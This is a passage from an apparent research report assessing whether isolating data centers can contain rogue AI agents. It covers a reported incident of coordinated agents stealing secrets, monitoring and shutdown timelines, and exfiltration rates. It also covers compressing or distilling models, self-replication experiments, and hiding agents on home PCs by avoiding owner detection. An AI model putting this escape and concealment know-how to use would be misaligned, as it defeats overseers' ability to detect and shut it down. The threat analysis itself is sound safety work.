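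OpenAI has since set two 30-minute limits. Software that reads the agents' written reasoning should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and it pages them at any hour for the most severe alerts. If staff can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that one of these severe alerts is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a system to end tests automatically if nobody responds, and Axios reports that the company's goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe issues.

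Together, the limits allow up to an hour between the software's first warning and a pause. At 1 Gbit/s, 450 GB could leave in that hour. That is less than a tenth of the 10T model and not quite all of Mistral Large 4, but enough for 33 copies of a 27B model. At 10 Gbit/s, 4.5 TB could leave, which is nearly all of the 10T model. The plan therefore works for large models as long as the outbound link is slow. OpenAI is also restricting its research clusters to a short list of approved outside destinations and adding alarms for unusually large transfers.

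If the same limits had applied on July 19, staff would have paused the tests by about 13:03, more than an hour and a half before agents read the 956 secrets. The rule about uncertainty may matter even more than the speed. In June, staff could let a run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have to show that the alert was false before letting the run continue, and that alert was correct.

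OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. But OpenAI made this claim after studying the attack in detail, and could have adjusted the monitoring to the behaviour it had just seen. The claim is therefore weaker evidence of how quickly the software would recognise something new. The 30-minute limits also start only once the software detects something, so they don't shorten the time to detection.

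Pausing a test is also easier than pausing a product. When OpenAI stops an internal experiment on a false alarm, it loses some research time. A cloud company that paused its customers' services every time staff were still unsure after 30 minutes would lose customers, so it would probably demand stronger evidence and take longer to act.

### How long intruders usually go unnoticed

More data exists on how long human intruders take to detect. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises the investigations that Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, carried out in 2025. The median intruder was in the network for 14 days before anyone noticed, up from 11 the year before. For espionage, the median was 122 days. Intruders using one backdoor, which hides on network equipment that security software rarely covers, stayed for nearly 400 days.

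OpenAI's eleven and a half days are close to the overall median, but one incident isn't enough to establish that this is typical for AI agents. The espionage figure seems more relevant to an agent trying to stay hidden. Many ordinary criminals reveal themselves when they demand a ransom, which lowers the overall median. Over 122 days, an agent could send out 5 TB at under 4 Mbit/s, about the data rate of a video stream.

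An AI developer has some advantages over the companies in Mandiant's sample. It can read its agents' reasoning and record every command they give, while a company with a human intruder usually has to piece together what happened from incomplete logs. But an agent doesn't have to break in, and its normal work may involve running code and moving files all day. Mandiant's figures also leave out intrusions that nobody found.

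In 52 percent of Mandiant's cases, the affected organisation found the first evidence of the intrusion, up from 43 percent in 2024. How soon a developer detects an intrusion may therefore depend partly on whether the victim knows whom to call. Hugging Face had found OpenAI's server name in its own investigation, but the two companies connected their cases only on July 20, when OpenAI got in touch about stolen passwords.

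### The agent on its developer's hardware

Isolation is most likely to work against an agent that still depends on its developer's hardware. The developer knows where the model is running, can stop it without a court order, and can stop hundreds of agents at once because they all rely on the same few servers. Isolating an internal model with no customers does little harm to others. OpenAI's research model, for example, was used by only a few of its staff. The records also survive, and METR could examine the transcripts of about 1,300 agents afterwards.

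According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside AI companies could plausibly start a small unauthorised deployment but couldn't hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it running through a high-priority effort to shut it down. The July incident fits that conclusion. Hundreds of agents worked together for days while nobody was looking for them, and OpenAI was able to stop its tests once it tried.

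Even so, OpenAI didn't find everything at once. It reported on July 23 that all work involving the research model's family had stopped, but on July 29 it found and shut down another version of the model, which had little traffic. That was ten days after the alert, even though OpenAI was searching its own computers with full authority and outside help. If that version had been running on another company's servers, OpenAI would have had to learn that it existed and then persuade that company to turn it off.

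## How models are made small enough for ordinary machines

A 27-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per weight can be copied out of a data center in under two minutes and run on a gaming PC. Cutting off data centers can therefore contain rogue AI agents only if models that small can't do much harm, and developers keep finding ways to fit more ability into less memory. They can store each weight in fewer bits (quantization) or train a small model on a large one's answers (distillation). An ordinary computer can also run a model too big for its graphics card by keeping part of it in main memory.

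### Rounding the weights

Four bits can represent 16 values, so 4-bit quantization rounds each weight to one of 16 levels. Because weights vary a lot in size across a model, the software splits them into small groups and gives each group its own spacing between levels, called the scale.

In the made-up group of eight weights below, the largest is 0.70. The levels are the whole numbers from −8 to 7 multiplied by the scale. A scale of 0.10 puts the top level at 0.70. The software divides each weight by 0.10, rounds the result and stores only the whole number. When the model runs, the chip multiplies the stored number by 0.10. The last row gives the same weights at 2 bits, which allow only four levels.

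| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weight | 0.12 | −0.33 | 0.07 | 0.70 | −0.21 | 0.03 | −0.56 | 0.28 |
| Stored number (4 bits) | 1 | −3 | 1 | 7 | −2 | 0 | −6 | 3 |
| Weight in use (4 bits) | 0.10 | −0.30 | 0.10 | 0.70 | −0.20 | 0.00 | −0.60 | 0.30 |
| Weight in use (2 bits) | 0.23 | −0.23 | 0.23 | 0.70 | −0.23 | 0.23 | −0.70 | 0.23 |

The eight weights took up 128 bits at 16 bits each. At 4 bits each, they take up 32 bits, plus 16 for the scale. Real groups often have 32 or 128 weights, so the scale adds half a bit per weight or less. The average error in the example is about 0.02 at 4 bits and 0.10 at 2 bits, where the smallest weight, 0.03, becomes 0.23.

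One unusually large weight can make rounding less accurate for its whole group. If the largest weight were 7.0 instead of 0.70, the scale would have to be 1.0, and six of the other seven weights would round to zero. Some methods prevent this by reversibly mixing the weights before rounding, which spreads a large value over many weights. Others use more bits for the layers where errors do the most damage. Simple methods need no further training and can compress a finished model within hours.

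### What fewer bits cost

Reducing a model's numerical precision to 8 bits barely affects its performance. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight models as customer-service agents and found no significant drop in their scores at 8 bits.

Storing a model's weights at 4 bits each also seems to lower its scores little on most tests. Migdał's *Benchmarking Qwen3.8 27B quantizations* compares versions of an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The 17 GB 4-bit version did as well as the 55 GB original on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks in which an agent works through a command line. The 4-bit version fits on a 24 GB gaming card with room for about 64,000 tokens of context. The 10.7 GB 2-bit version did somewhat worse, and it wrote about a quarter more tokens on the tasks that it and the original both solved. The 1-bit version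 did no better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, and letting it reason for longer lowered its score.

Compression hurts performance more on longer tasks. In *NariQ*, Kim (2026) tested the same Alibaba model on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 software tasks that each take an agent about 150 tool calls and 50 minutes. One existing 3-bit version had scored 96.9 percent on competition mathematics, against 97.7 percent for the original, but it solved only 63 percent as many DeepSWE tasks as the original.

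Kim then built NariQ, a compression method for agents. Many methods use short pieces of web text to decide which rounding errors matter. NariQ instead uses records of the uncompressed model working as an agent. It counts errors only in the tokens the model wrote, not in the long files and program outputs it read. The table shows each version's results as a share of the uncompressed model's.

| Version | Bits per weight | DeepSWE tasks solved | Terminal-Bench score |
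|---|---|---|---|
| Existing | 4.16 | 90% | 94% |
| Existing | 3.00 | 63% | 87% |
| Existing | 2.50 | 54% | 75% |
| NariQ | 3.00 | 107% | 102% |
| NariQ | 2.50 | 105% | 96% |
| NariQ | 2.00 | 75% | 84% |

The figures above 100 percent are noise, since the 3-bit version solved only three more tasks than the original, 47 versus 44. The rows for existing versions come from Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed models and that used different agent software. Kim was also testing his own method, on a single model and with one attempt per DeepSWE task. If the result holds up, though, an agent that can handle an hour of software work fits in an 8.4 GB file.

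The model would still need memory for its context. Migdał measured a cache of about 2.3 GB per 32,000 tokens for it, so the 92,000 tokens of a typical DeepSWE task need 6.6 GB. The total of 15 GB barely fits on a 16 GB card.

Final scores can also hide damage from compression. In Jang and colleagues' tests, Google's Gemma 4 31B often called tools that weren't available to it, and 4-bit compression raised the share of such calls from 19.5 to 38.3 percent. Its final score barely changed, because the benchmark allows ten failed calls per task. With only two allowed, the 4-bit version would have scored about 17 points lower than the original. Models that rarely made this mistake before compression were mostly unaffected. An agent breaking into a company's network may have less room for error than the benchmark allows, because a single wrong command can set off an alarm.

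*Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) found no statistically significant loss of accuracy when four coding models were compressed to 4 bits, but the models' behaviour changed. Before compression, one 7B model solved 17 problems without running any code and 10 by testing and revising its programs. After one kind of compression, it solved none without running code and 25 by testing and revising. The study could easily have missed a real loss of accuracy, because even the strongest model solved only 14 percent of the problems before compression and 11 percent after.

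Small differences in tests of compressed models mean little. Schwartz (2026), in *Benchmarking Quantized LLMs for Local Coding Agents Part 3*, got better early results from 8-bit and 5-bit files of a 35B model than from the 16-bit file, which timed out more often. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) cites work by Dong and colleagues in which 4-bit compression lowered performance by 1 to 3 percent on planning and tool use but by 10 to 15 percent on real-world applications. A fair estimate is that 4-bit compression lowers performance by 0 to 15 percent, with losses toward the upper end on tasks that are long or leave little room for error.

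However, quantization can't shrink the largest models enough to run on home computers. Going from 16 bits per parameter to 2.5 makes a file 6.4 times smaller. A model with 9.7T parameters, Li's estimate for GPT-5.5, would still take up 3 TB, enough to fill 95 gaming cards with 32 GB each. Most of the reduction has to come from using a model with fewer parameters.

### Training a small model on a large one's answers

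In distillation, the large model is called the teacher and the small one the student. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. The developer collects prompts, such as programming tasks.
2. The teacher answers them, writing out its reasoning and any commands it gives to tools.
3. The developer throws out bad answers, for instance programs that fail their tests.
4. The student trains on the rest, adjusting its weights so that each token the teacher wrote becomes more probable.

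A richer version uses the teacher's probabilities as well as its words. Suppose the text so far is "The server is". The teacher gives "down" a probability of 70 percent, "offline" 20 percent and "slow" 10 percent, while the student gives them 40, 20 and 40 percent. Training reduces this quantity, added up over all possible next tokens:

teacher's probability × ln(teacher's probability ÷ student's probability)

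Here the sum is about 0.25, and it reaches zero only when the two sets of probabilities match. The student learns more from each token this way, because the full probabilities also show that "offline" would have been acceptable. Developers of closed models seldom give customers these probabilities, but an agent that holds its own weights can calculate them.

Distillation can greatly improve a small model. In Epoch AI's data, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B scored 47 percent on GPQA Diamond, the science test that Migdał used. A version that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on answers from its much larger R1 model scored 62 percent. By May 2025, an 8B model trained on answers from a newer version of R1 had reached 61 percent.

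The amount of training data varies enormously. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples. A model called s1-32B started from the same Qwen model, was trained on 1,000 examples in 26 minutes on 16 H100s, and reached 59.6 percent. So few examples can't have added much scientific knowledge. Qwen probably already had that knowledge, and the examples trained it to reason at length before answering. Distillation takes much less data and computing when the student needs only a new way of working than when it lacks the underlying knowledge.

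A single server could handle even the larger amount. If the 800,000 examples averaged 5,000 tokens (an assumed figure), they would contain 4 billion tokens. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, or 7.7 × 10²⁰ operations for a 32B student. Eight H100s, each doing 400 trillion useful operations per second, would need just under three days for one pass through the data. Producing the answers could take longer, about nine days on a server generating 5,000 tokens per second, which is a tenth of the rate that NVIDIA's claim implies for 10 kilowatts.

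Distillation seems to transfer methods of working better than stored facts. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, Qwen3.5 27B scored 55 on its index of agent tasks, ahead of 46 for OpenAI's GPT-5 at medium effort. On a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers, Qwen did worse, scoring −42 to GPT-5's −10. It is unclear how much of Qwen's ability came from distillation, but the pattern fits Li's finding that facts take up parameters while reasoning can be compressed. An agent can look up a fact it knows it is missing, but not when it has confidently made one up instead.

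Rare skills may also transfer poorly through distillation. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3, a large open-weight model, on exploiting flaws in a web browser. It trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, and The Decoder suggests that distillation may be the reason. A plausible explanation is that American models usually refuse to write exploits for strangers, so a model trained on their answers sees few examples to learn from. A rogue agent distilling itself would not have this problem.

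A distilled model could still perform badly. *QLORA SFT Distillation Effects on Qwen3.6 27B Agentic Coding Harness Fluency* (2026), a community article based on single runs, found that the results of distilling a 27B coding agent depended heavily on the choice of training records and the software around the model.

The teacher has to produce its answers before anyone cuts it off, but the training can happen later and elsewhere. At 4 bytes per token, the 4 billion tokens take up 16 GB, slightly less than the 17 GB file of a 27B model at 4 bits. The agents at OpenAI were online for eleven and a half days, longer than the nine days in the illustration, but they would also have needed exclusive use of a server.

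Most agents would have no reason to distill a model, because they can download a small one that somebody else has already trained. Distillation matters mainly for an agent trying to pass on something no public model has.

### Sparse models and ordinary memory

Mixture-of-experts models, also called sparse models, suit weak machines because the chip reads only the active parameters for each token. In *Quantization Insights*, slb350 measured about 11 tokens per second from the dense Qwen3.5 27B and 75 from a sparse 30B model of similar file size on the same machine. One would expect a large difference in speed because the sparse model uses only about 3B parameters per token, a ninth as many as the dense model, though slb350 attributes the difference to the dense model's design.

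Sparse models also make it practical to keep part of the weights in main memory, which is much cheaper than a graphics card's memory and much slower. The time per token is at least:

(bytes read from the card ÷ card's speed) + (bytes read from main memory ÷ main memory's speed)

A gaming PC might have a graphics card with 24 GB of memory that can be read at 1,000 GB per second, and 64 GB of main memory that can be read at 80 GB per second. The 66 GB file of Mistral Small 4, a sparse model, would fit with a third of it on the card and the rest in main memory. The model reads about 3.6 GB per token, which would take 31 milliseconds and limit it to at most 32 tokens per second. Mistral Medium 3.5, a dense model, has to read its entire 80 GB file for each token and would write just over one token per second. A sparse design therefore lets this PC run a model about four times the size of a 27B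 model at a useful speed.

A model the size of Mistral Large 4 is still too large for the PC to run at a useful speed. Most of its 610 GB would have to stay on a solid-state drive, which might read 7 GB per second, and each token requires reading about 30 GB. The PC would produce a token roughly every four seconds, or about 20,000 a day. Bollinger and colleagues estimate 5 million a day for a highly active agent, an amount that would take this PC most of a year.

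### How far portable models lag behind

In August 2025, Epoch AI compared frontier models with the best open-weight models that fit on one top gaming graphics card, which cost under $2,500. The small models matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 53 on Artificial Analysis' general index in late July 2025, and OpenAI's o1 had scored 52 the previous December. Epoch cautioned that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

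Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists no newer version of this comparison, but other results from 2026 suggest that the lag hasn't grown. In April, Artificial Analysis judged that models under 32B parameters had reached the level of GPT-5, then eight months old, although it compared them with GPT-5 at low and medium effort. In August, Willison (2026) reported that Qwen3.8 27B scored 52 on the general index, one point behind GLM-5.2, a 753B model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) had matched GLM-5.2 to GPT-5.4, released in early March. By these comparisons, a model small enough for a gaming card was five months or a little more behind a leading closed model.

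Each step in the comparison adds error, and the index itself changes. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* now gives the model a score of 20 instead of 52, apparently because the company revised the index. The two scores aren't comparable, but the change is a reason not to read too much into a one-point gap between a model with 27 billion parameters and one with 753 billion. A harder set of tests might show a larger gap. The small model also takes almost half an hour per task in the index because it writes so much, and it would take longer on a slower card.

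The lag is shorter when open-weight models of any size are counted. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 the best open models trailed the best closed models by four months on average. It counts an open model as having caught up if it is not significantly worse than the closed one. If the open model has to score higher, the lag rises to six months. Epoch says the true gap may be larger because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers don't always release their best models.

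This shorter lag applies to people with servers. GLM-5.2 would need about 470 GB of memory at 4 bits per weight, including the usual 25% overhead, so we can't infer much from it about what a gaming PC can do.

Hacking ability is more relevant to a rogue agent than general scores. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put large open models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On short tasks that test one skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, it got only as far as the older Opus 4.5, a lag of nearly seven months. AISI treats the simulation result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. The simulations also have no defenders trying to stop the attack.

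Other estimates are similar or less favourable to open models. In October, Epoch AI estimated the cyber lag at 6 to 7 months, based on the newer GLM-5.3. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models, although it was probably the best open model for cyber work when it came out. The newsletter Interconnects objects that both CAISI and Epoch test models with very simple agent software, while developers train them to work inside more elaborate programs. Better software could raise the scores of both open and closed models, and it is hard to say which would gain more.

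None of these studies measured how far models that fit on one gaming card lag behind the best models in hacking, which is the most important figure for the containment argument. The lag is probably longer than the 4 to 7 months for large open models, and a year is a reasonable guess. Compression hurts performance on long tasks more than on short ones, and even large open models fall further behind on AISI's long attack than on its short tests.

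Cutting off data centers can therefore contain models of any given ability only for a limited time. If a frontier model released today were barely able to keep itself running and spread, a model that fits on a gaming PC might be able to do the same in about a year, and isolating data centers wouldn't stop it.

Defenders can reply that the frontier will have moved on by then, and that they will have spent the year using better models to find and fix security holes. AISI describes the lag as preparation time. The strength of this reply depends on the target. A bank that updates its systems every week may be much harder to break into next year, even for a better model, while a home router that is never updated will be just as easy. The lag therefore does more to protect well-run organisations than to stop an agent from finding machines to run on.

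The remainder premise is that whatever runs outside the large facilities is too weak to matter. It looks fairly sound for shrunken versions of today's best closed models, but less so every month for the abilities those models had a year ago.

### Whether the aims move too

A rogue agent that moves to a smaller model may not stay the same agent, but it probably does if that model is a quantized copy, which has the same weights, slightly rounded. Jang and colleagues found that compressed models made the same mistakes as the originals, in some cases more often. When the 4-bit Gemma called tools that weren't available to it, only 0.18 percent of those calls were to tools that the original had never tried. If habits survive compression this well, aims probably do too, though a habit of calling the wrong tool is very different from an aim, and the tests didn't go below 4 bits. Jang and colleagues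 also cite evidence that compression can weaken behaviour that developers trained in for safety, so a compressed agent might keep its aims but lose some of its restraint.

Distillation is less reliable, because the student learns only from the teacher's answers. A student trained on an agent's programming work would learn to program, but perhaps not what the programs were for. Aims can also transfer through data that seems unrelated to them. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) had a model with a preference for owls write lists of numbers, then trained another copy of the original model on the lists. The second model came to prefer owls too. The preference did not transfer when the teacher and student came from different base models, as a closed frontier model and a downloaded 27B model would.

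The agent could instead write training examples that teach its aims openly. It would then have to check that the student had adopted those aims and wasn't just imitating the examples. Human developers don't have a dependable way to do that.

An agent that downloads a ready-made model can pass on its aims only as written instructions. The new model might refuse them, but refusals are a weak barrier in open-weight models. AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by repeating the request a few times. It also notes that anyone with the weights can often reverse the training that makes a model refuse.

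If an agent's original aim came from an instruction, giving a different model the same instruction is enough for it to pursue that aim. At OpenAI, agents running on a different model could continue the work of the Hugging Face attackers because they had the same assignment.

An agent whose aims came from its training has a reason not to shrink itself unless it would otherwise be shut down, because a small successor might pursue different aims or even work against it. This is somewhat reassuring about whether an agent that plans carefully would shrink itself, but less so about the damage if it did. A small model could follow instructions to copy itself to every machine it can reach without sharing the original's aims.

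## Running agents on scattered consumer and business hardware

A rogue agent could run a complete small model on each ordinary computer it uses, or split one large model across many of them over the internet. Small models already run fast enough for agent work on a good gaming PC. A split model can be far more capable, but it responds very slowly.

### A small model on every machine

NVIDIA's RTX 5090, a top gaming card with 32 GB of memory, can run a 4-bit version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B at about 80 tokens per second, according to the model's download page (gittensor-model-hub, *Qwen3.8 27B NVFP4*). Running nonstop, the card would produce about 7 million tokens a day, more than the 5 million that Bollinger and colleagues estimate for a highly active agent.

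The weights take up 18.8 GB, which leaves enough memory for the model's full context of 262,144 tokens. The card processed a prompt of about 62,000 tokens in 8.5 seconds and one of about 243,000 tokens in 90 seconds. The uploader ran these tests, but other people's results are in the same range. Hessling's 19 runs of an older 27B model on the same card included agent tasks. *Qwen 3.6 27B Dense on a 5060 Ti* describes a programmer's tests on a mid-range card with 16 GB. *Silicon Showdown* (Javat and Kazakov, 2026) compares NVIDIA cards with Apple computers, and oMLX's *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B* gives a user's result for a newer Apple chip.

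| Machine | Model | Tokens per second, one session | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090, 32 GB | 27B dense, 4 bits | 81 | gittensor-model-hub |
| RTX 5090, 32 GB | 27B dense, 5 bits | 55 | Hessling |
| RTX 5090, 32 GB | 30B sparse | 151 | Javat and Kazakov |
| RTX 5060 Ti, 16 GB | 27B dense | 31 | *Qwen 3.6 27B Dense on a 5060 Ti* |
| RTX 5060 Ti, 16 GB | 35B sparse | 98 | *Qwen 3.6 27B Dense on a 5060 Ti* |
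| Apple M4 Pro, 64 GB | 30B sparse | 54 | Javat and Kazakov |
| Apple M5 Max, 128 GB | 35B sparse | 96 | oMLX |

An agent with a long record of past steps would run slower than some of these speeds. Javat and Kazakov's longest prompts had about 500 tokens. In Hardware Corner's *Apple M5 Max for Local LLMs* (2026), a sparse 120B model on the M5 Max slowed from 88 tokens per second with 4,000 tokens of context to 65 with 32,000. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) found that several models took about twice as long per token at long contexts on a DGX Spark, NVIDIA's desktop with 128 GB of memory.

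An agent can avoid much of this slowdown by summarising its work and starting again from the summary. Belcak and colleagues made agents do this whenever their context reached a set threshold, and tested thresholds as low as 6,000 tokens. Across six sets of long tasks, accuracy changed by between −3.7 and +5.6 percentage points. When agents wrote a new summary after every action, Claude Opus 4.5 did as well as before or better, while GPT-5.6 Sol lost two to three points. The largest context in a typical task was only 7,000 to 9,000 tokens.

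Short contexts also let several agents share a card. With 16 sessions at once, gittensor-model-hub's RTX 5090 produced 1,029 tokens per second in total, enough for almost 18 highly active agents. The card has room for about 276,000 tokens of cache, or 17,000 per session, which would be plenty for agents that summarise after every action. However, the main experiments used two strong closed models, and a 27B model might leave something important out of its summary without detecting the omission.

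One gaming PC can therefore host an agent that writes programs, searches files and operates other computers through a command line. The agent would often fail at longer jobs, as the uncompressed 27B model did on more than half of Kim's software tasks.

Models run much more slowly when they don't fit on the graphics card and have to sit partly in the PC's main memory. Javat and Kazakov got 2.3 tokens per second from a dense 70B model with a quarter of its layers outside the RTX 5090, and 4.7 from a sparse 80B model with 28 percent outside. *NVIDIA DGX Spark vs Mac Studio vs RTX-4080* (2025) reports 12 tokens per second for a sparse 120B model that ran mostly on the PC's CPU, well below the limit of about 30 set by memory speeds alone.

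Desktops with 128 GB of shared memory handle such models better. The same comparison gives 41 tokens per second for the 120B model on a DGX Spark. Belcak and colleagues fitted a sparse 230B model onto one by storing it at about 3 bits per weight. Dense models are still slow on these machines. HotHardware's *Ryzen AI Halo Review* measured only six to seven tokens per second for a 70B model at 3 bits.

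There are also far fewer of these desktops than gaming PCs, and a memory shortage has made them harder to buy. Tom's Hardware's *Exploring Apple Silicon's local AI performance with the Mac Studio* (2026) tested a Mac with 128 GB of memory that had cost about $3,700. By the time of the review, Apple had stopped offering more than 64 GB in that model, and buyers had to wait over two months.

### Palisade's replication study

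*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, published by the research organisation Palisade in May 2026, is the most direct test of whether a model this small can set up working copies of itself. In some runs, open-weight models copied themselves from one test machine to another, and the copies could repeat the process.

The hardware was cheap to rent. The 27B model ran on a single A100, an older data-center accelerator, for $1 to $2 an hour, and the 122B model ran on two H100s for $5 to $8 an hour. The larger model's weights took up about 119 GB. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make. In one demonstration, the 27B model took 2 hours and 41 minutes to make a chain of three copies on rented machines in different countries, and then the researchers stopped it.

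But the study is weak evidence of how an agent would fare on the open internet. The researchers built the target machines for the test, each with one easily exploited flaw and none of the defences a company would normally have. They also gave the agent each target's address. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* itself says that finding reachable, vulnerable servers with suitable GPUs is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

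None of the copies ran on consumer hardware. The claim that a gaming PC would be enough is inferred from the size of the smaller models, which are under the 40B-parameter limit that Epoch AI uses for models that fit on an RTX 5090. The measured speeds support this inference, but only about running the model. A gaming card can hold only a compressed version of the 27B model, while Palisade's A100 had room for the original.

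A compressed version may be worse at the many small steps of copying. Gittensor-model-hub's version passed all five of its uploader's tool-use tests, while another 4-bit version of the same model passed two. Five tests are too few to rank the versions, but the gap gives reason to doubt that every compressed 27B model would do as well as Palisade's. In Anthropic's October experiments, models under 30B struggled to complete the whole copying sequence.

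### One large model split across many machines

Pipeline splitting divides a large model by layers across several machines, which can be home computers or servers. The 610 GB file of Mistral Large 4, for example, would barely fit on 20 gaming PCs that each have a 32 GB graphics card. Each PC passes a list of numbers to the next, and the last one chooses the new token and sends it back to the first.

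The PCs can't start on the next token early, because each token depends on the one before it, as *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets* (2026) explains. The time per token for one session is therefore at least:

number of machines × (delay per link + computing time per machine)

A link between homes in different regions typically adds a delay of 50 milliseconds. With 20 machines, the links alone would take 1 second per token. If each machine also needs 10 milliseconds to run its layers, the total is 1.2 seconds per token. At that speed, an agent would need more than two months to write what a highly active agent writes in a day.

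Running sessions in parallel would raise the total output without making any single session faster. Each PC in the example works for only 10 milliseconds out of every 1,200, so it could handle 120 sessions in turn, and the group would produce 100 tokens per second. But each session would need memory for its cache, and the 20 cards have only 30 GB to spare, enough for about one session with a long context. Adding machines would provide more memory but increase the delay.

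Slow upload speeds are another limit. If the list of numbers takes up 16 kB per token and each home can upload 20 Mbit/s, a link could carry about 150 tokens per second, which is enough for writing. But reading 100,000 tokens of documents would require sending 1.6 GB over each link, which takes 11 minutes even if all the links send data at once. By comparison, the single RTX 5090 reads a 120,000-token prompt into its 27B model in 26 seconds.

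Speculative decoding speeds up generation because a helper model guesses several tokens, which the large model can check in one trip through the chain. Gittensor-model-hub's helper model yields about 2.9 tokens per check. At that rate, the 20 PCs would generate two to three tokens per second. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the technique to a model split between a user's device and a cloud server.

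Petals, a 2022 project, showed that a model can run split across computers connected over the internet. Volunteers each hosted some layers of BLOOM, an open 176B-parameter model, and together their consumer GPUs produced about one token per second. Volunteers' computers often disconnected, so the developers added ways to replace missing machines and spread the load, according to *An Explorative Study on Distributed Computing Techniques in Training and Inference* (2025).

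Newer systems are faster, but still slow. *Parallax* (2025) adds the central request scheduling that Petals lacked, and shortens the slowest 1 percent of responses by a factor of up to 2.6 compared with earlier systems. *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (2026) presents BloomBee, which raises total output by up to 76 percent over Petals and a similar system, and cuts the average delay by up to 43 percent. If a session on Petals ran at one token per second, a 43 percent cut in delay would bring it to less than two tokens per second. BloomBee is designed for offline jobs, where no one is waiting for an answer and only total output matters.

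Machines in the same building can do much better, because the delay between them is often under a millisecond. Willison describes in *NVIDIA DGX Spark + Apple Mac Studio = 4x Faster LLM Inference* how the company EXO Labs connected two different desktops so that each did the part of the work it was better at. An office or university with 20 good workstations would be a far better place for a large model than 20 homes. It would also be easier to isolate, since one network connection serves all the machines.

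Splitting a model across several machines helps defenders, because losing any one machine interrupts the model. If each of 20 home PCs has a 5 percent chance of going offline in a given hour, the chance that all 20 stay online is 36 percent. If responders removed a random tenth of an agent's machines, they would break 88 percent of its 20-machine chains, at least until the agent replaced the lost machines. If each machine ran a complete small model instead, the same action would remove only a tenth of the models.

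An agent might still use a split model occasionally and rely on small models on single machines for everything else. At one token per second, a 2,000-token answer takes 33 minutes, which is tolerable for a plan the agent needs once a day.

### Training over the internet

Training a model on scattered machines is harder than running one on them, because home connections are far too slow for the constant exchange of updates that training normally requires. Methods based on DiLoCo reduce this traffic by letting each participant train its own copy of the model for many steps before the changes are combined. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that these methods also tolerate participants joining and leaving.

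*Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) describes a 72B model trained over the internet on 1 trillion tokens. The paper calls it the largest collaborative run of its kind, about seven times the scale of the previous record. At six operations per parameter per token, the run took about 4.3 × 10²³ operations.

That is tiny by frontier standards. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, each doing 400 trillion useful operations per second, would do about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, and the internet run used roughly 0.1 percent of that. At the same efficiency, Colossus 2, the largest known AI site, could complete the internet run in about 12 minutes.

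The participants in the 72B run probably weren't using gaming PCs, either. Standard training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a 72B model needs over 1.1 TB, about as much as a server with eight large accelerators has. A 32 GB gaming card could train a model of at most 2B parameters this way. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tests a 1.5B model over connections of 100 to 200 Mbit/s and acknowledges that each device's memory limits the model's size. Splitting the model between participants would ease that limit but increase traffic. *DiLoCoX* (2025) reports that its method can train a 107B model over 1 Gbit/s links, but between clusters rather than homes.

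An agent confined to home computers could not train a frontier model in any useful time. The hypothetical network of 100,000 hijacked gaming cards, averaging 2,500 H100-equivalents, would need 11 years to do the computing that 100,000 H100s do in 100 days, even if memory and bandwidth were no problem. Adjusting an existing small model takes much less computing, and an agent could do it on a single good card.

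### Homes and offices as hosts

A home computer is an unreliable place to run an agent, mainly because its owner wants to use it. A game and a 27B model won't both fit in most graphics cards' memory. Gittensor-model-hub's settings reserve 97 percent of the RTX 5090's memory, so the owner's next game would stutter or fail to start. An agent could stop whenever the owner was active, but it would lose those hours of computing time.

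Owners might also notice heat and noise. In *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (2026), a mid-range gaming card warmed from about 41 °C to between 57 and 65 °C within a minute of starting work, even with small models. Many cards turn their fans off when idle and start them at around those temperatures. An owner who hears the fans running every night when nobody is using the PC might become suspicious, or might assume it is installing updates.

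The electricity bill is a weaker clue. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) apparently puts the power draw of an RTX 5090 running a 27B model at about 306 watts. Running around the clock, the card would use 7.3 kilowatt-hours a day, which would cost about $33 a month at an assumed 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Apple computers would be even harder to detect this way. Javat and Kazakov found that one produced up to 23 times as many tokens per unit of energy as the RTX 5090, though with a model of only 1.5B parameters.

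Switching off a PC only pauses a small model that runs entirely on it. The weights and the agent's notes stay on the disk, and a fast drive can load 18.8 GB in about three seconds when the PC starts again. The disruption is greater for a model split across several machines, because one missing machine stops the whole chain.

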